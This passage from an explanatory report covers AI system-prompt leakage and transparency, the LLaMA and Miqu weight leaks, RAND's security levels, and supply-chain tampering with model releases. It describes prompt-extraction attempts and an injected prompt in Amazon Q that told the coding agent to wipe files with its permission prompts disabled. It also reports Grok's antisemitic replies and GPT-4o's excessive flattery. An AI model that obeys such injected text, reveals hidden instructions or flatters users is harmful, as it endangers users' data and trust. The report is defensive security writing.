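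The check at run time is more promising here, if it covers the complete text that the model receives. Before sending a request, Heron could compute a hash of everything except the parts that are supposed to vary, such as the date and the conversation. If the hash isn't on the list of approved prompts, Heron would send the last approved prompt instead and alert an engineer. A check like this would have caught xAI's appended instructions on the first request after 11 pm.

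A staged release limits the damage from faults the checks miss. The company uses the new prompt for, say, 1% of requests, watches the answers for a few hours and then extends it to the rest. With a staged release, Grok would still have posted antisemitic replies in July, but perhaps a hundredth as many. This works best for faults that are easy to see. The word limit in Claude Code's prompt, for example, could have gone unnoticed in a small trial.

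xAI could also have rolled back to the previous version. Its staff saw the bad replies on the morning of July 8, but the bot kept running until after three in the afternoon, and xAI then disabled it altogether. An engineer can roll back without knowing which sentence is at fault. The previous day's version was at least free of the new problem, so the experiments with individual lines could have waited. The rollback would have had to include the code that assembles the prompt, because restoring the prompt file alone would have left the old instructions in place.

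Reverting a system prompt doesn't remove what a bot has already published. A week later, xAI found that its new model, Grok 4, searched the web when users asked for its surname and came back with the "MechaHitler" meme. The company had to add a line to the prompt telling Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity.

After the July failure, xAI deleted the old instructions and reran the threads that had triggered Grok's behavior. It also reported new monitoring and new pre-release steps but did not describe them. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company was publishing the bot's new system prompt on GitHub, as it had promised in May.

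### Whether xAI kept its published prompts current

The July failure was a poor start for that promise. Willison complained in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the sentence about offending people appeared nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. He concluded that xAI was updating the repository by hand and urged it to publish each prompt automatically on deployment. That would be an improvement, but an automated script would have to publish what the model actually receives, because one that copied only the main prompt file would also have missed the July text.

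For a while xAI was more open about its prompts. When it corrected Grok 4's surname problem, it published the new lines on GitHub. *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), an assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that follows AI risks, found in November that xAI regularly released the full text of its prompts. The repository then covered Grok 3, Grok 4, the bot on X, a feature that explains posts, and text that xAI adds to requests from outside developers.

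After that the updates seem to have stopped, with the last one in November 2025. A news article from January 2026, *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"*, reported that xAI had last updated Grok's published safety rules two months before. At the end of May, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks the repository, showed the last change as six months old, although it still described the repository as "actively updated".

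xAI probably kept changing its prompts while the repository was idle, because it was still releasing models. *System Prompts Leaks*, a public collection of prompts that outsiders extracted, includes one for Grok 4.2, a later version than any on the Future of Life Institute's list. In April 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts of its chat products. So xAI appears to have kept its promise for about half a year, with one important gap, then let it lapse until at least the end of May 2026.

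In July 2026 xAI published the code of Grok Build, its coding agent, including the prompts. Willison (2026) noticed that the prompt for its sub-agents, now public, tells the model not to reveal it.

### Why a model can repeat its prompt

Telling a model to keep its system prompt secret helps less than it might seem, even when the prompt isn't on GitHub. The model receives the system prompt and the user's words as one long sequence of text. Markers separate the two, and training teaches the model to give the operator's instructions priority. But the model works out each next word from the whole sequence, and the ability that lets it quote a customer's document also lets it quote its own instructions. The instruction to keep the prompt secret is part of the same text, and the model will usually, but not always, obey it.

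Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers properly fixed with parameterised queries. In these, the program sends the command and the user's data separately, and the database never treats the data as a command. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo, quoted by ReversingLabs, points out that language models have no equivalent, so every defence "lowers probability without reaching zero".

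It is hard to tell from the public record how far above zero the success rate of extraction attempts stays. *System Prompts Leaks* also holds prompts from OpenAI and Google, and by early October 2026 it had 25 contributors and 68,020 stars on GitHub, according to beam's *Is asgeirtj/system_prompts_leaks still actively maintained?* (2026). But the collection leaves out failed attempts, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate. Not every company resisted extraction, either. When OpenAI released a study mode for ChatGPT in July 2025, Willison asked for its instructions in several ways and got the same text each time.

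The agreement between those answers matters because a model can also output a false prompt. GPT-5's prompt was harder to extract, and the attempts show how people check. Willison found that the model could give the date when he used it through OpenAI's API, although his request hadn't included it, so OpenAI had to be adding hidden text. Another user, Tommy Hughes, extracted what looked like that text, including a wordiness setting with the value 3. Similar wording had leaked from ChatGPT before, and when Willison asked GPT-5 about the setting, its answer was about 3 out of 10. These matches don't prove that the extracted text is real, but they would be an odd coincidence if it weren't. Willison learned less about the prompt of Grok 4 Heavy, xAI's most expensive version at the time. Its refusal to show the prompt may have been a display bug, and a copy that someone obtained may have come from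 a web search for the ordinary Grok 4 prompt.

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* recommends assuming that a system prompt will leak. The prompt "should not be considered a secret" or used as a security control, and it should not contain passwords or access keys. Ordinary code should decide who may do what, because it gives the same answer every time and an auditor can inspect it.

One example in the entry is a bank's chatbot whose prompt mentions a transaction limit of $5,000 a day. OWASP warns that an attacker who learns the limit can get around it, but that is true only if the bank relies on the model to enforce it. Most banks print such limits on their websites, and customers still can't exceed them because the bank's computers refuse the payment.

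OWASP goes further and recommends avoiding the use of system prompts to control behaviour where possible. Few companies will follow this advice. ChatGPT's study mode, for example, consists largely of its instructions, and no filter outside the model could make ChatGPT a patient tutor. The advice makes more sense for rules that, if broken, would cost somebody money or expose their data.

Hidden text other than the system prompt can also leak. El Yadini (2026), in *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please*, describes a customer-support assistant that never revealed its system prompt but exposed its tool calls, internal documents and the output of its safety classifier. El Yadini argues that only filtering the output fixes this, because a rule in the prompt screens the question and not the answer. In September, OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its list, which drew on thousands of real incidents. According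 to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the new edition renames the entry "hidden context exposure" and extends it to anything in the model's input that users aren't meant to see.

### Moving a key and a refund limit into server code

Suppose Heron's makers add a support assistant that can give customers their money back. The first version of its prompt contains everything the assistant needs:

```text
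You are Heron's support assistant.
To issue a refund, call the payments service with the key EXAMPLE-KEY-123.
Never refund more than $50 on an order without a manager's approval.
```

A customer who gets the assistant to repeat this prompt has the key and can use it to issue refunds without the assistant if the payments service is reachable from outside. A customer can also get $500 without extracting the prompt, by persuading the model that a manager has approved that amount.

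In the second version the model can only ask for a refund. It does so through a tool, which is a function on Heron's server:

```text
You are Heron's support assistant.
To ask for a refund, use request_refund with the order number and the amount.
Refunds above $50 on an order need a manager. Tell the customer if this applies.
```

```python
LIMIT = 5000  # cents per order

def request_refund(session, order_id, cents):
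    order = find_order(order_id, owner=session.customer_id)
    if order is None or cents <= 0:
        return "refused"
    total = order.refunded + cents
    if total > order.paid:
        return "refused"
    if total > LIMIT:
        send_to_manager(order, cents)
        return "waiting for a manager"
    payments.refund(order, cents, key=vault.get("PAYMENTS_KEY"))
    order.refunded = total
    return "refunded"
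```

The server fetches the key from a secrets store at payment time, and the model never receives it. The server takes the customer's identity from the login session, so nobody can claim another customer's order by typing its number.

Say a customer has paid $120 and convinces the model that the whole sum is due. The model requests 12,000 cents. The function finds that this is over 5,000 and passes the request to a manager, whatever the model believes. The customer then tries $40 twice. The first request goes through. On the second the total would be $80, and that one goes to the manager too. (A real version would also lock the order while it checks, or two requests at the same instant could both pass.)

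The limit stays in the prompt so the assistant can explain it, but an attacker who reads a leaked copy now learns nothing useful. The model can still mistakenly grant $50 to someone who doesn't deserve it. The server can't judge the customer's story, so it caps the loss per order instead. The function also returns only a few words, because anything it returns becomes part of the model's input and might appear in an answer.

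The old key remains in the repository's history and perhaps in logs of past conversations, so Heron's makers still have to cancel it and issue a new one.

### Secret or public

Companies have reasons to keep their prompts secret. OWASP counts configuration among an AI system's critical intellectual property, and good instructions can take real work to write. OpenAI wrote its study mode instructions with teachers, scientists and experts on learning, and a competitor could paste them into its own product. But a prompt is a weak trade secret if users can get it by asking the product. A company can also publish a prompt without giving up all rights in it. xAI released its prompts under the GNU Affero General Public License, a copyleft licence that applies even when people only use the software over a network.

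Secrecy might also keep attackers from studying the defences. If the prompt lists forbidden subjects, a reader knows which phrasings to avoid. In one OWASP scenario, an attacker extracts the rules and then works around them. But OWASP also expects attackers to discover most of the rules by using the product and watching what it refuses. Secrecy probably slows down impatient attackers but does little against anyone prepared to send a few hundred messages.

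The argument for publishing system prompts is that outsiders can then check what a company tells its model to do. Anthropic has published the prompts of its Claude chat products since August 2024 and promised to log its changes to them. Willison converted the published prompts into dated files and used them to compare the prompts for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. In August 2026 he quoted a notice in the Claude Opus 5 prompt about US export controls, which had led Anthropic to suspend two of its models that June. In it, Anthropic tells Claude to confirm the suspension and describe the controls fairly, without offering opinions. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that subject, so it is useful for outsiders to be able to read the instruction.

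Developers who build on a model have a more practical reason to want its system prompt disclosed. After finding GPT-5's hidden text, Willison wrote that he would be much more comfortable with it if he knew exactly what it contained. Anthropic's system prompt page doesn't cover its service for developers. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no transparency about the system prompts of the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for AI models undertake to include the system prompt in a Model Report, which goes to the regulator and need not be public.

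xAI has since learned that a readable prompt can also become evidence. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, is suing the company over fake sexualised images of her that Grok created. According to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026), the system prompt is central to the claim. Asato's lawyers allege that it told the model there were "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" and that it should "assume good intent". A summary by AInauten's *Labour MP suing Elon Musk's xAI* describes the instructions as publicly posted. The company, now called SpaceXSI, denies liability, as Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026) reports. Other companies' lawyers may well take this as a reason to publish nothing, although a court can order a company to hand over a secret prompt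 as well.

For chat products, the case for publishing the system prompt looks stronger, because a well-designed prompt contains little that an attacker could use and tends to leak anyway. But the published copy has to match the live one. In July 2025, people trying to find out what had gone wrong with Grok read its prompts on GitHub, as xAI had invited them to do. They found a plausible cause there, but xAI later blamed lines in a part of the prompt that it had never published.

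## LLaMA and Miqu: model weights leaked by authorised recipients

A company can replace a faulty model or system prompt on its own server, but anyone else who has the model's weights can keep using the old version. In 2023 and 2024, Meta and the French company Mistral AI each gave weights to a limited group of outsiders, and the files soon became public. As far as anyone knows, nobody broke into either company.

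### LLaMA, 2023

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Anyone could apply for the weights, but Meta decided case by case which academics, civil society groups, government bodies and industrial labs would get them, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. About a week later somebody posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023) gives the day as Thursday, and CyberScoop gives it as Friday. The link led to a torrent, which has no central server to shut down because people who download the file also pass pieces of it on to others. Somebody also proposed adding the torrent to Meta's GitHub page for LLaMA, to "save bandwidth".

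Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who goes by shawwn on GitHub, found the torrent too slow and looked through the files that had already arrived. One contained a working download link to Meta's servers, which the leaker had apparently left in by accident. Presser shared the link, and Meta disabled it about two hours later. Ninety minutes after that, a full copy was on Cloudflare's R2 storage, where downloads are free. A script on Presser's GitHub page could download all four models (235 GB) in 98 minutes.

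That stray link is also the main evidence that an approved recipient leaked LLaMA. In an interview transcript that shawwn posted, Presser reasons that Meta generated a separate link for each person it approved, and so could look up whose link was in the torrent. This is plausible, but Meta didn't confirm it in its statement to Vice, where it complained only that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process". Somebody could also have taken the link from an approved researcher.

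On March 20 Meta's agent sent GitHub a copyright notice about Presser's repository. Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement* (2023) included the sentence about "all or most of the forks" that Anthropic would also use, and GitHub disabled the whole network of 403 repositories. Presser's repository contained a script for fetching the weights from elsewhere, so disabling it did not delete the weights, which were still on the computers of everyone who had downloaded them. The notice probably made LLaMA harder to find for people who hadn't heard of the torrent, but only for a while, because Presser's page was later readable on GitHub again.

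In June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They thought Meta should have known LLaMA would spread. They asked how many researchers had received the weights, how Meta had vetted those researchers, and whether it had considered letting them use the model on its own servers instead. A dishonest researcher could then have shared a password but not the weights.

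### Miqu, 2024

Around January 28, 2024, a user called Miqu Dev uploaded an unfamiliar model with 70 billion parameters to Hugging Face. According to VentureBeat, people noticed that it used the same prompt format as Mistral's models and came close to OpenAI's GPT-4, then the leading model, on one benchmark. Some guessed that the new model's name, Miqu, was short for "Mistral quantized".

Quantising a model means storing each parameter with fewer bits, like rounding 0.48213 to 0.5. This makes the file much smaller and the model a little worse. At 16 bits per parameter, 70 billion parameters take up 140 GB. The three versions miqudev uploaded in *miqu-1-70b* were 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 GB.

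Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed the guess, writing that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model. Mistral had built it on Llama 2, the successor to LLaMA, so that a few selected customers could start work quickly. The leak still had some commercial cost, because early tests found Miqu as good as or better than Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model, as The Decoder reported.

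Mensch, the chief executive, didn't demand that Hugging Face remove the files. He suggested an edit to the leaker's page under the title *Might consider attribution*. The files were still there ten months later. Other people had meanwhile converted Miqu back to 16 bits, which doesn't restore the lost detail but makes the model easier to train further. One of them, wolfram, used such a copy to make *miqu-1-103b-GGUF*, a model with 103 billion parameters and 120 layers, by stacking overlapping blocks of Miqu's 80 layers. Hugging Face still offered this larger model in August 2026. Its maker argues that nobody can own the copyright in weights that a machine produced, whereas Meta assumed in its notice to GitHub that it owned the copyright in LLaMA's weights.

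A watermark in a model is a hidden mark that its maker can recognise. Suppose Heron's makers train a model of their own and give it to three customers. They could train each copy to answer a meaningless secret phrase with a different word, say "birch", "cedar" or "maple". If a copy on 4chan answers "cedar", they know which customer's copy leaked. They could also make tiny changes to the parameters, but a thief who quantises the model might erase those without meaning to. Mensch didn't explain which method Mistral used, or whether the watermark led the company to the customer's employee.

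A watermark of this kind may deter a recipient who knows about it, and it helps a company decide whom not to trust again. LLaMA's download link could point to a recipient only because the leaker had carelessly left it in the torrent, whereas a watermark is part of the model itself. But a watermark does not stop a leaked model from running, and people kept using and modifying Miqu after Mensch said it was watermarked.

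### Why weights are harder to lose than code

The leaked Claude Code was of little use without a model to call. Leaked weights are the model itself, though running them also takes suitable hardware and code, which is often public for common designs. Figures from RAND (2024), an American research organisation, show why theft is attractive. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a stolen model would cost an estimated half a cent or less for about 750 words.

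One early user ran the largest LLaMA on a single rented graphics card with 80 GB of memory, for $1.50 an hour. Today's largest open models need more memory, and Kimi K3, at 1.56 TB, would take twenty such cards just to load. This rules out most hobbyists, but not companies, governments or criminal groups with money.

Leaked weights also run offline, where the developer can't log requests, block dangerous ones or suspend an account. In the senators' example, ChatGPT refused to write a note "pretending to be someone's son asking for money", but LLaMA wrote it. Safety training would have helped only up to a point. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone with the weights can switch off external filters and can undo a model's refusals with enough further training.

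The developer also cannot recall or repair the copies. In April 2025 OpenAI found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users too much, and it returned everyone to the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published. If someone leaks Heron's source code, its makers can change their passwords and fix the bugs that the code exposed, and customers who update will be safer. A developer could also publish a safer version of a leaked model, but a fraudster who can already use the old version has no reason to switch.

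Unauthorised access to a model is less serious than a leak of its weights, although news reports may call both a leak. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Anthropic was investigating a claim that outsiders had used Claude Mythos Preview, a model limited to about 40 companies, through a vendor's systems. David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, estimated that thousands of people at those companies probably had access, and thought that a leak "was bound to happen". The trusted group was again large enough to make an accident likely. But Anthropic's statement concerned use of the model, not a copy of the weights, and a company can end unauthorised use by closing accounts and changing keys.

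### How long it takes to copy a model

The large size of model weights helps the people guarding them. An employee can memorise a system prompt's main rules or photograph a page of code, but nobody can copy a trillion numbers that way. The time needed to copy a model over a connection is the number of parameters times the bits used for each, divided by the connection's speed in bits per second.

The largest LLaMA model has 65 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up 1.04 trillion bits, or 130 GB. Copying them takes about 17 minutes at 1 gigabit per second, or about 12 days at 1 megabit per second. The table adds a model with a trillion parameters and shows the effect of quantising each model to 4 bits before copying it.

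| Model | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 billion parameters, 16 bits | 130 GB | 17 minutes | 12 days |
| 65 billion parameters, 4 bits | 32.5 GB | 4 minutes | 3 days |
| 1 trillion parameters, 8 bits | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 93 days |
| 1 trillion parameters, 4 bits | 500 GB | 67 minutes | 46 days |

Without a limit on outgoing traffic, a thief can copy any of these models overnight. With a limit of 1 Mbit/s, copying the trillion-parameter model takes weeks or months, during which somebody may notice the constant traffic. The same limit protects the smaller model much less, because a 4-bit copy takes only a few days to transfer. The limit gives the company more time to detect a theft but doesn't raise an alarm, so a thief can still copy the whole model if nobody monitors the traffic.

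RAND proposes much tighter limits, set as a share of the model's size. For researchers who need to run their own code on the weights, it suggests keeping total output below 1% of that size per year. At a higher level of security, it suggests a limit of perhaps 5% per year on all continuous outgoing connections from the protected machines. Hardware such as low-capacity cables would enforce this limit, so an intruder couldn't lift it by changing a setting.

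For a 1 TB model, 5% is 50 GB a year. A thief who used the entire allowance would need 20 years to steal the full file and 10 years to steal a 4-bit copy. RAND warns that in models made of many specialised parts, even a quarter of the parameters might be dangerous. The thief could have a quarter of the 4-bit copy in two and a half years. RAND therefore advises companies setting the limit to assume that a model's useful size is at most a tenth of its actual size. This would reduce the allowance to 5 GB a year, and stealing a quarter of the 4-bit copy would take 25 years.

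Limits per person can add up. RAND also suggests that approved researchers might each get 1 GB of output a month, with a maximum of, say, 50 accounts. One account would need almost 42 years to extract the 500 GB copy in the table, but all fifty would need only ten months. Their combined allowance of 600 GB a year is 60% of a 1 TB model, not 1%. An attacker who has taken over the company's login system might well control all fifty accounts.

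RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about these limits. An allowance of 50 GB a year is about 1.6 kilobytes, or roughly 250 English words, per second. A chatbot that writes 50 words a second for each user would reach that limit with five users. A company could spread its customers over many separate installations, each with its own allowance, but a thief inside several of them could take a different part of the model from each. The limits look much more practical for a model that only a research team uses than for a popular product.

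A thief may also avoid the network, since a terabyte fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Such a limit would not have helped Meta or Mistral, because they deliberately sent the weights out.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND built its recommendations around five security levels, drawing on interviews with about thirty experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. It defines each level by the attackers a system should be able to withstand, and each level includes the measures of those below it.

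| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypted weights, a log of who accessed them |
| SL2 | Professionals making untargeted or moderate attempts | Weights only on servers, security tests by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | No direct reading of the weights, even by authorised staff |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state-backed groups | Separate protected machines, hardware limits on all outgoing traffic |
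| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network outside production use, eight independent layers of defence |

By this scale, the LLaMA and Miqu leaks were insider cases, even though the insiders worked for other organisations. Unlike SL2, SL3 tries to stop insiders, mainly by letting people use the weights without being able to copy them. A researcher might send the model text and get text back, or work in a room from which no data can leave. At most 20 people could copy the weights, and no outside service would have access to them. A company that followed these rules couldn't have emailed download links to academics or given a customer a copy of a model.

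That protection would have hindered some of the research Meta shared LLaMA to support, because studying problems such as bias and false answers sometimes requires looking at the parameters. RAND acknowledges that many existing tools for debugging models and studying how they work need full access to the weights and would break its SL3 rules. The isolated room would solve this for a few people, but not for hundreds of university groups around the world.

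The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed increasingly about the higher levels. Some believed that the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, others that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. The first version of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, turns that level into requirements for AI data centres, but its publication isn't evidence that anyone has met them.

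Developers' own commitments are mostly safety policies that tie stronger security to more capable models. Anthropic and OpenAI both published such policies in 2023, and the European Union has since legally required adequate protection for the most capable models. RAND reviewed the voluntary policies in 2024, found that they hadn't yet set out concrete security plans, and offered its security levels as a blueprint. A promise to reach SL3, for example, is more useful than a promise of "strong security" because an auditor could check the developer's security against the SL3 list.

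Outsiders have little evidence for judging whether companies meet a given security level. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker gives a personal estimate of where the labs stand, noting that the real answer isn't public. The speaker also says that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, and expected labs to reduce this. A lab that allows it doesn't meet SL2, however secure its data centre is, because a thief will take the least protected copy.

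### How long a secret model stays valuable

There is a case against spending heavily on any of this. Casper and colleagues cite estimates from 2024 and 2025 that the best models with open weights were only 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and the gap is probably shorter now. Someone who steals a leading model therefore gets it only some months before a similar one is free to download. Miqu came close to GPT-4 on a benchmark in January 2024. The Hugging Face page for the larger model made from Miqu, as saved in August 2026, showed 28 downloads in the previous month. That count covers only one version of one descendant, but it fits the general pattern that leaked models lose their appeal once better ones are free.

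Competitors can also catch up without stealing weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) deals with the techniques and know-how behind better models. Unlike weights, these can leak in a short conversation or from a glance at a screen. Rivals who learn them still have to pay for training, but many can afford to.

A few months can matter a great deal, though. Anthropic limited Mythos to a small group of companies to let them strengthen their defences before a wider release. If attackers had obtained the weights in that period, they would have had the model before most defenders did, and Anthropic could not have cut them off. A stolen model may also be more dangerous than an open one of similar general ability. Developers who plan to publish weights can leave dangerous material out of the training data, and Casper and colleagues report that this has substantially reduced some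 models' knowledge of topics related to biological weapons. A company that expects to keep its weights private may rely on filters instead, and a thief can run the model without them.

A company needs to keep a model's weights secret only while the model can do something harmful that freely available models can't. If that period is a year, a traffic limit that delays theft by two and a half years is nearly as good as one that prevents it, provided the thief can't use part of the model sooner. A limit that delays theft by three days is useful only if someone is available to notice and stop the theft in that time.

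## Amazon Q and a counterfeit OpenAI model: tampering on the way to users

In July 2025 Amazon released a version of its coding agent that contained an outsider's instructions to delete users' files. Ten months later someone copied the page of an OpenAI model on Hugging Face and added a program that stole passwords. Such tampering threatens the people who download the files, whereas the leaks of Claude Code and Miqu mainly hurt the companies that made them.

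### How an outsider changed an Amazon release

Amazon Q Developer is a coding agent from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. Programmers can use it through an extension for Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. The extension's source code is in a public GitHub repository, where anyone can propose a change by opening a pull request, but only accounts with write permission can merge it.

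AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the attack to an "inappropriately scoped" GitHub token in the settings of CodeBuild, the service that builds the extension. A token is a password that one program uses to log in to another. CodeBuild needs one to fetch the code, but this token also let its holder change the code.

In a second bulletin, AWS (2025) explains how the attacker got the token. CodeBuild could automatically build a stranger's pull request without anyone at AWS accepting it. The build ran the stranger's code, which could read the token from the build machine's memory. The attacker used this method to gain access to the repositories for the extension and a toolkit for .NET programmers.

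Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* traces the next steps using GitHub's public records. On July 13 the attacker stored a harmful file in the repository and changed the packaging script to fetch that file and build it into the extension. The script did this only for production releases, so tests on any other build would have run clean code. AWS released the result as version 1.84.0 on July 17.

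The file contained a prompt telling the agent to return the computer to "a near-factory state" and erase files and cloud resources, according to 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*. The code around the prompt started the agent with its permission questions switched off, so it would not have asked the user before deleting anything.

A syntax error prevented this. AWS writes that it stopped the malicious code from executing. According to Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*, the code did run when someone opened the editor, but its call to the agent failed. The attacker claimed to have made the prompt defective on purpose, as a warning. Customers kept their files through either the attacker's restraint or luck, since AWS doesn't credit any safeguard.

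SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025) reports more than 964,000 installations, based on the extension's page in Microsoft's marketplace. That is the total since the extension first appeared there, and AWS's bulletins don't give the number of people who received version 1.84.0. That version was the newest for about 31 hours, according to Zenity's timeline. Visual Studio Code normally updates extensions automatically, so many active users probably got it.

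AWS's engineers removed the attacker's change late on July 18 and released version 1.85.0 a few hours later. AWS also replaced the stolen credentials, withdrew 1.84.0 and told customers to delete any copies they still had. It reported that the attack had not affected any customer's resources.

AWS was slower to tell the public. It published its bulletin on the evening of July 23, after 404 Media had reported the story that morning. The bulletin at first said that somebody had "attempted" a change, but the July 25 version acknowledges that AWS distributed the malicious code. The attacker had wanted to see whether Amazon would admit what had happened, and Kevin McLaughlin, a reporter at The Information, concluded that AWS failed that test.

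AWS now advises customers not to build pull requests from strangers automatically, and to remove write permission from build credentials that don't need it. Either measure would have blocked this attack. A check of the finished package, like the one suggested for Heron's npm releases, might also have caught it. Anyone comparing the unpacked 1.84.0 with the previous version would have found new code that starts the agent without permission prompts.

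Limiting automatic builds to trusted people is easy to get wrong, though. In January 2026, AWS disclosed that the security company Wiz had found faulty filters in four other AWS repositories (*Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild*, 2026). The filters were meant to admit only approved account numbers, but they also accepted longer numbers that contained an approved one. If 12345 was approved, for example, 9123456 was accepted too. Wiz showed that it could change the code in one of the repositories. AWS fixed the filters within 48 hours, checked its other public repositories and found no sign that anyone else had used the flaw.

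### A copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter

In April 2026, OpenAI introduced Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text, according to The Hacker News (2026). Its address on Hugging Face is openai/privacy-filter, where "openai" is the account and "privacy-filter" is a name that any other account can also use. Somebody created Open-OSS/privacy-filter and copied OpenAI's model card, the page that describes the model, almost word for word. The copy also linked to OpenAI's real documentation.

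HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the instructions matched OpenAI's except that they told users to download the repository and run a script. The script first printed fake training results to look like an ordinary program for loading a model. Then a function with a name that suggested file verification fetched a command from a public website and secretly ran it. On Windows, this installed a program that collected browser passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and keys to other computers. On Macs and Linux machines, the hidden step failed without an error message.

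The AI security company HiddenLayer advises anyone who ran the script on Windows to wipe the machine and replace every password and key stored on it. Changing passwords isn't enough, because a thief with a stolen login cookie may be able to enter an account without the password or the second login step.

HiddenLayer found the malware on May 7, 2026. The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, before Hugging Face disabled it. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns, one of which was a first name, a last name and three digits. The download rate, nearly four per second, was also high for a specialised tool from an unknown account.

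HiddenLayer does not estimate the number of victims, and the download count can't be used to estimate it, even if only genuine downloads are included. One person or automated system can download the same files many times, and many people download a model without ever running it. Those who ran this one on a Mac or Linux machine escaped the theft. The inflated count probably helped the attacker by raising the repository to the top of a list where real people look for new models.

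HiddenLayer found six more repositories with a script nearly identical to the counterfeit's. Another account had uploaded them on April 24 under names that resembled those of popular models.

### Why loading a model can run code

The victims of the counterfeit had to run a script, but with some file formats, loading the weights is enough to run malicious code. Python programs have long saved models with pickle, the language's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file is a series of steps for rebuilding the stored objects, and a step can call a function by name, which complicated objects need. A malicious file can include a call to a function that runs commands, and an unprotected program will make that call before the model has finished loading.

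A plain tensor format such as safetensors has no step for calling functions. A tensor is a grid of numbers, and the file consists of a short description of each tensor followed by the numbers themselves. The description of one tensor might look like this:

```json
{"layer1.weight": {
  "dtype": "F16",
  "shape": [4096, 4096],
  "data_offsets": [0, 33554432]
}}
```

The loading program reads the first 33,554,432 bytes as a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of two-byte numbers. An attacker who changes those numbers can change how the model behaves, but the program never treats them as commands. To run code, the attacker would need a bug in the loading program.

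A safe format for the weights doesn't make the rest of the repository safe. Kimi K3's loading instructions, for example, allow Python code from the repository to run regardless of the weights' format. The counterfeit's script would have been just as dangerous alongside a safetensors file.

Hugging Face scans repositories for malware, dangerous pickle files and exposed passwords, and also uses two outside scanning services, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025). The counterfeit still reached the top of the trending list, probably in part because its script fetched the harmful command from another website and so contained little for a scanner to recognise. The attacker could also change that command without editing the repository.

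### How model signing works

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a signing standard that covers every file in a release. If Heron's makers publish a model of their own, signing and checking it work as follows:

1. A program computes the hash of every file in the release, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer.
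2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list and signs the list.
3. Heron's makers publish the list and the signature as one small file beside the model.
4. Before loading the model, a customer's program checks that the signature fits the list and that it comes from Heron's makers.
5. The program hashes the files it has downloaded and compares them with the list. It loads the model only if everything matches.

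The table shows what the customer's program would find after different kinds of tampering.

| What an attacker does | What the check finds |
|---|---|
| Changes the weights on the download page | Their hash differs from the one on the list |
| Changes the weights and the list | The signature no longer fits the list |
| Adds a script to the folder | A file that isn't on the list |
| Replaces everything and signs the new list | A valid signature from somebody else |
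| Changes the weights before Heron's makers sign them | Nothing wrong |

For step 4, the customer needs a reliable way to link a signature to Heron's makers. The makers could publish a key, but they would then have to guard the matching secret key for years. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, from the open-source signing project Sigstore, recommends instead that the signer log in with an existing identity, such as a company email account, and receive a certificate valid just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore records each signature in a public log. If a rogue employee signed a model in the company's name, the company could find the entry there, provided somebody was watching the log.

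IBM uses this method for its Granite models. IBM's *Signature verification* tells users to check that the signer is Granite.Preview@ibm.com and that they haven't added, removed or changed any files. IBM still labels the feature experimental.

Publishers have adopted model signing faster than users have adopted signature checks. NVIDIA signs models just before publishing them in its catalogue, and HiddenLayer says Google's model hub, Kaggle, has also adopted signing. But *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how companies load models onto their servers, finds that enforcing the check at download "remains manual", so an engineer can skip it and still load the model.

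### What signatures would have done in the two cases

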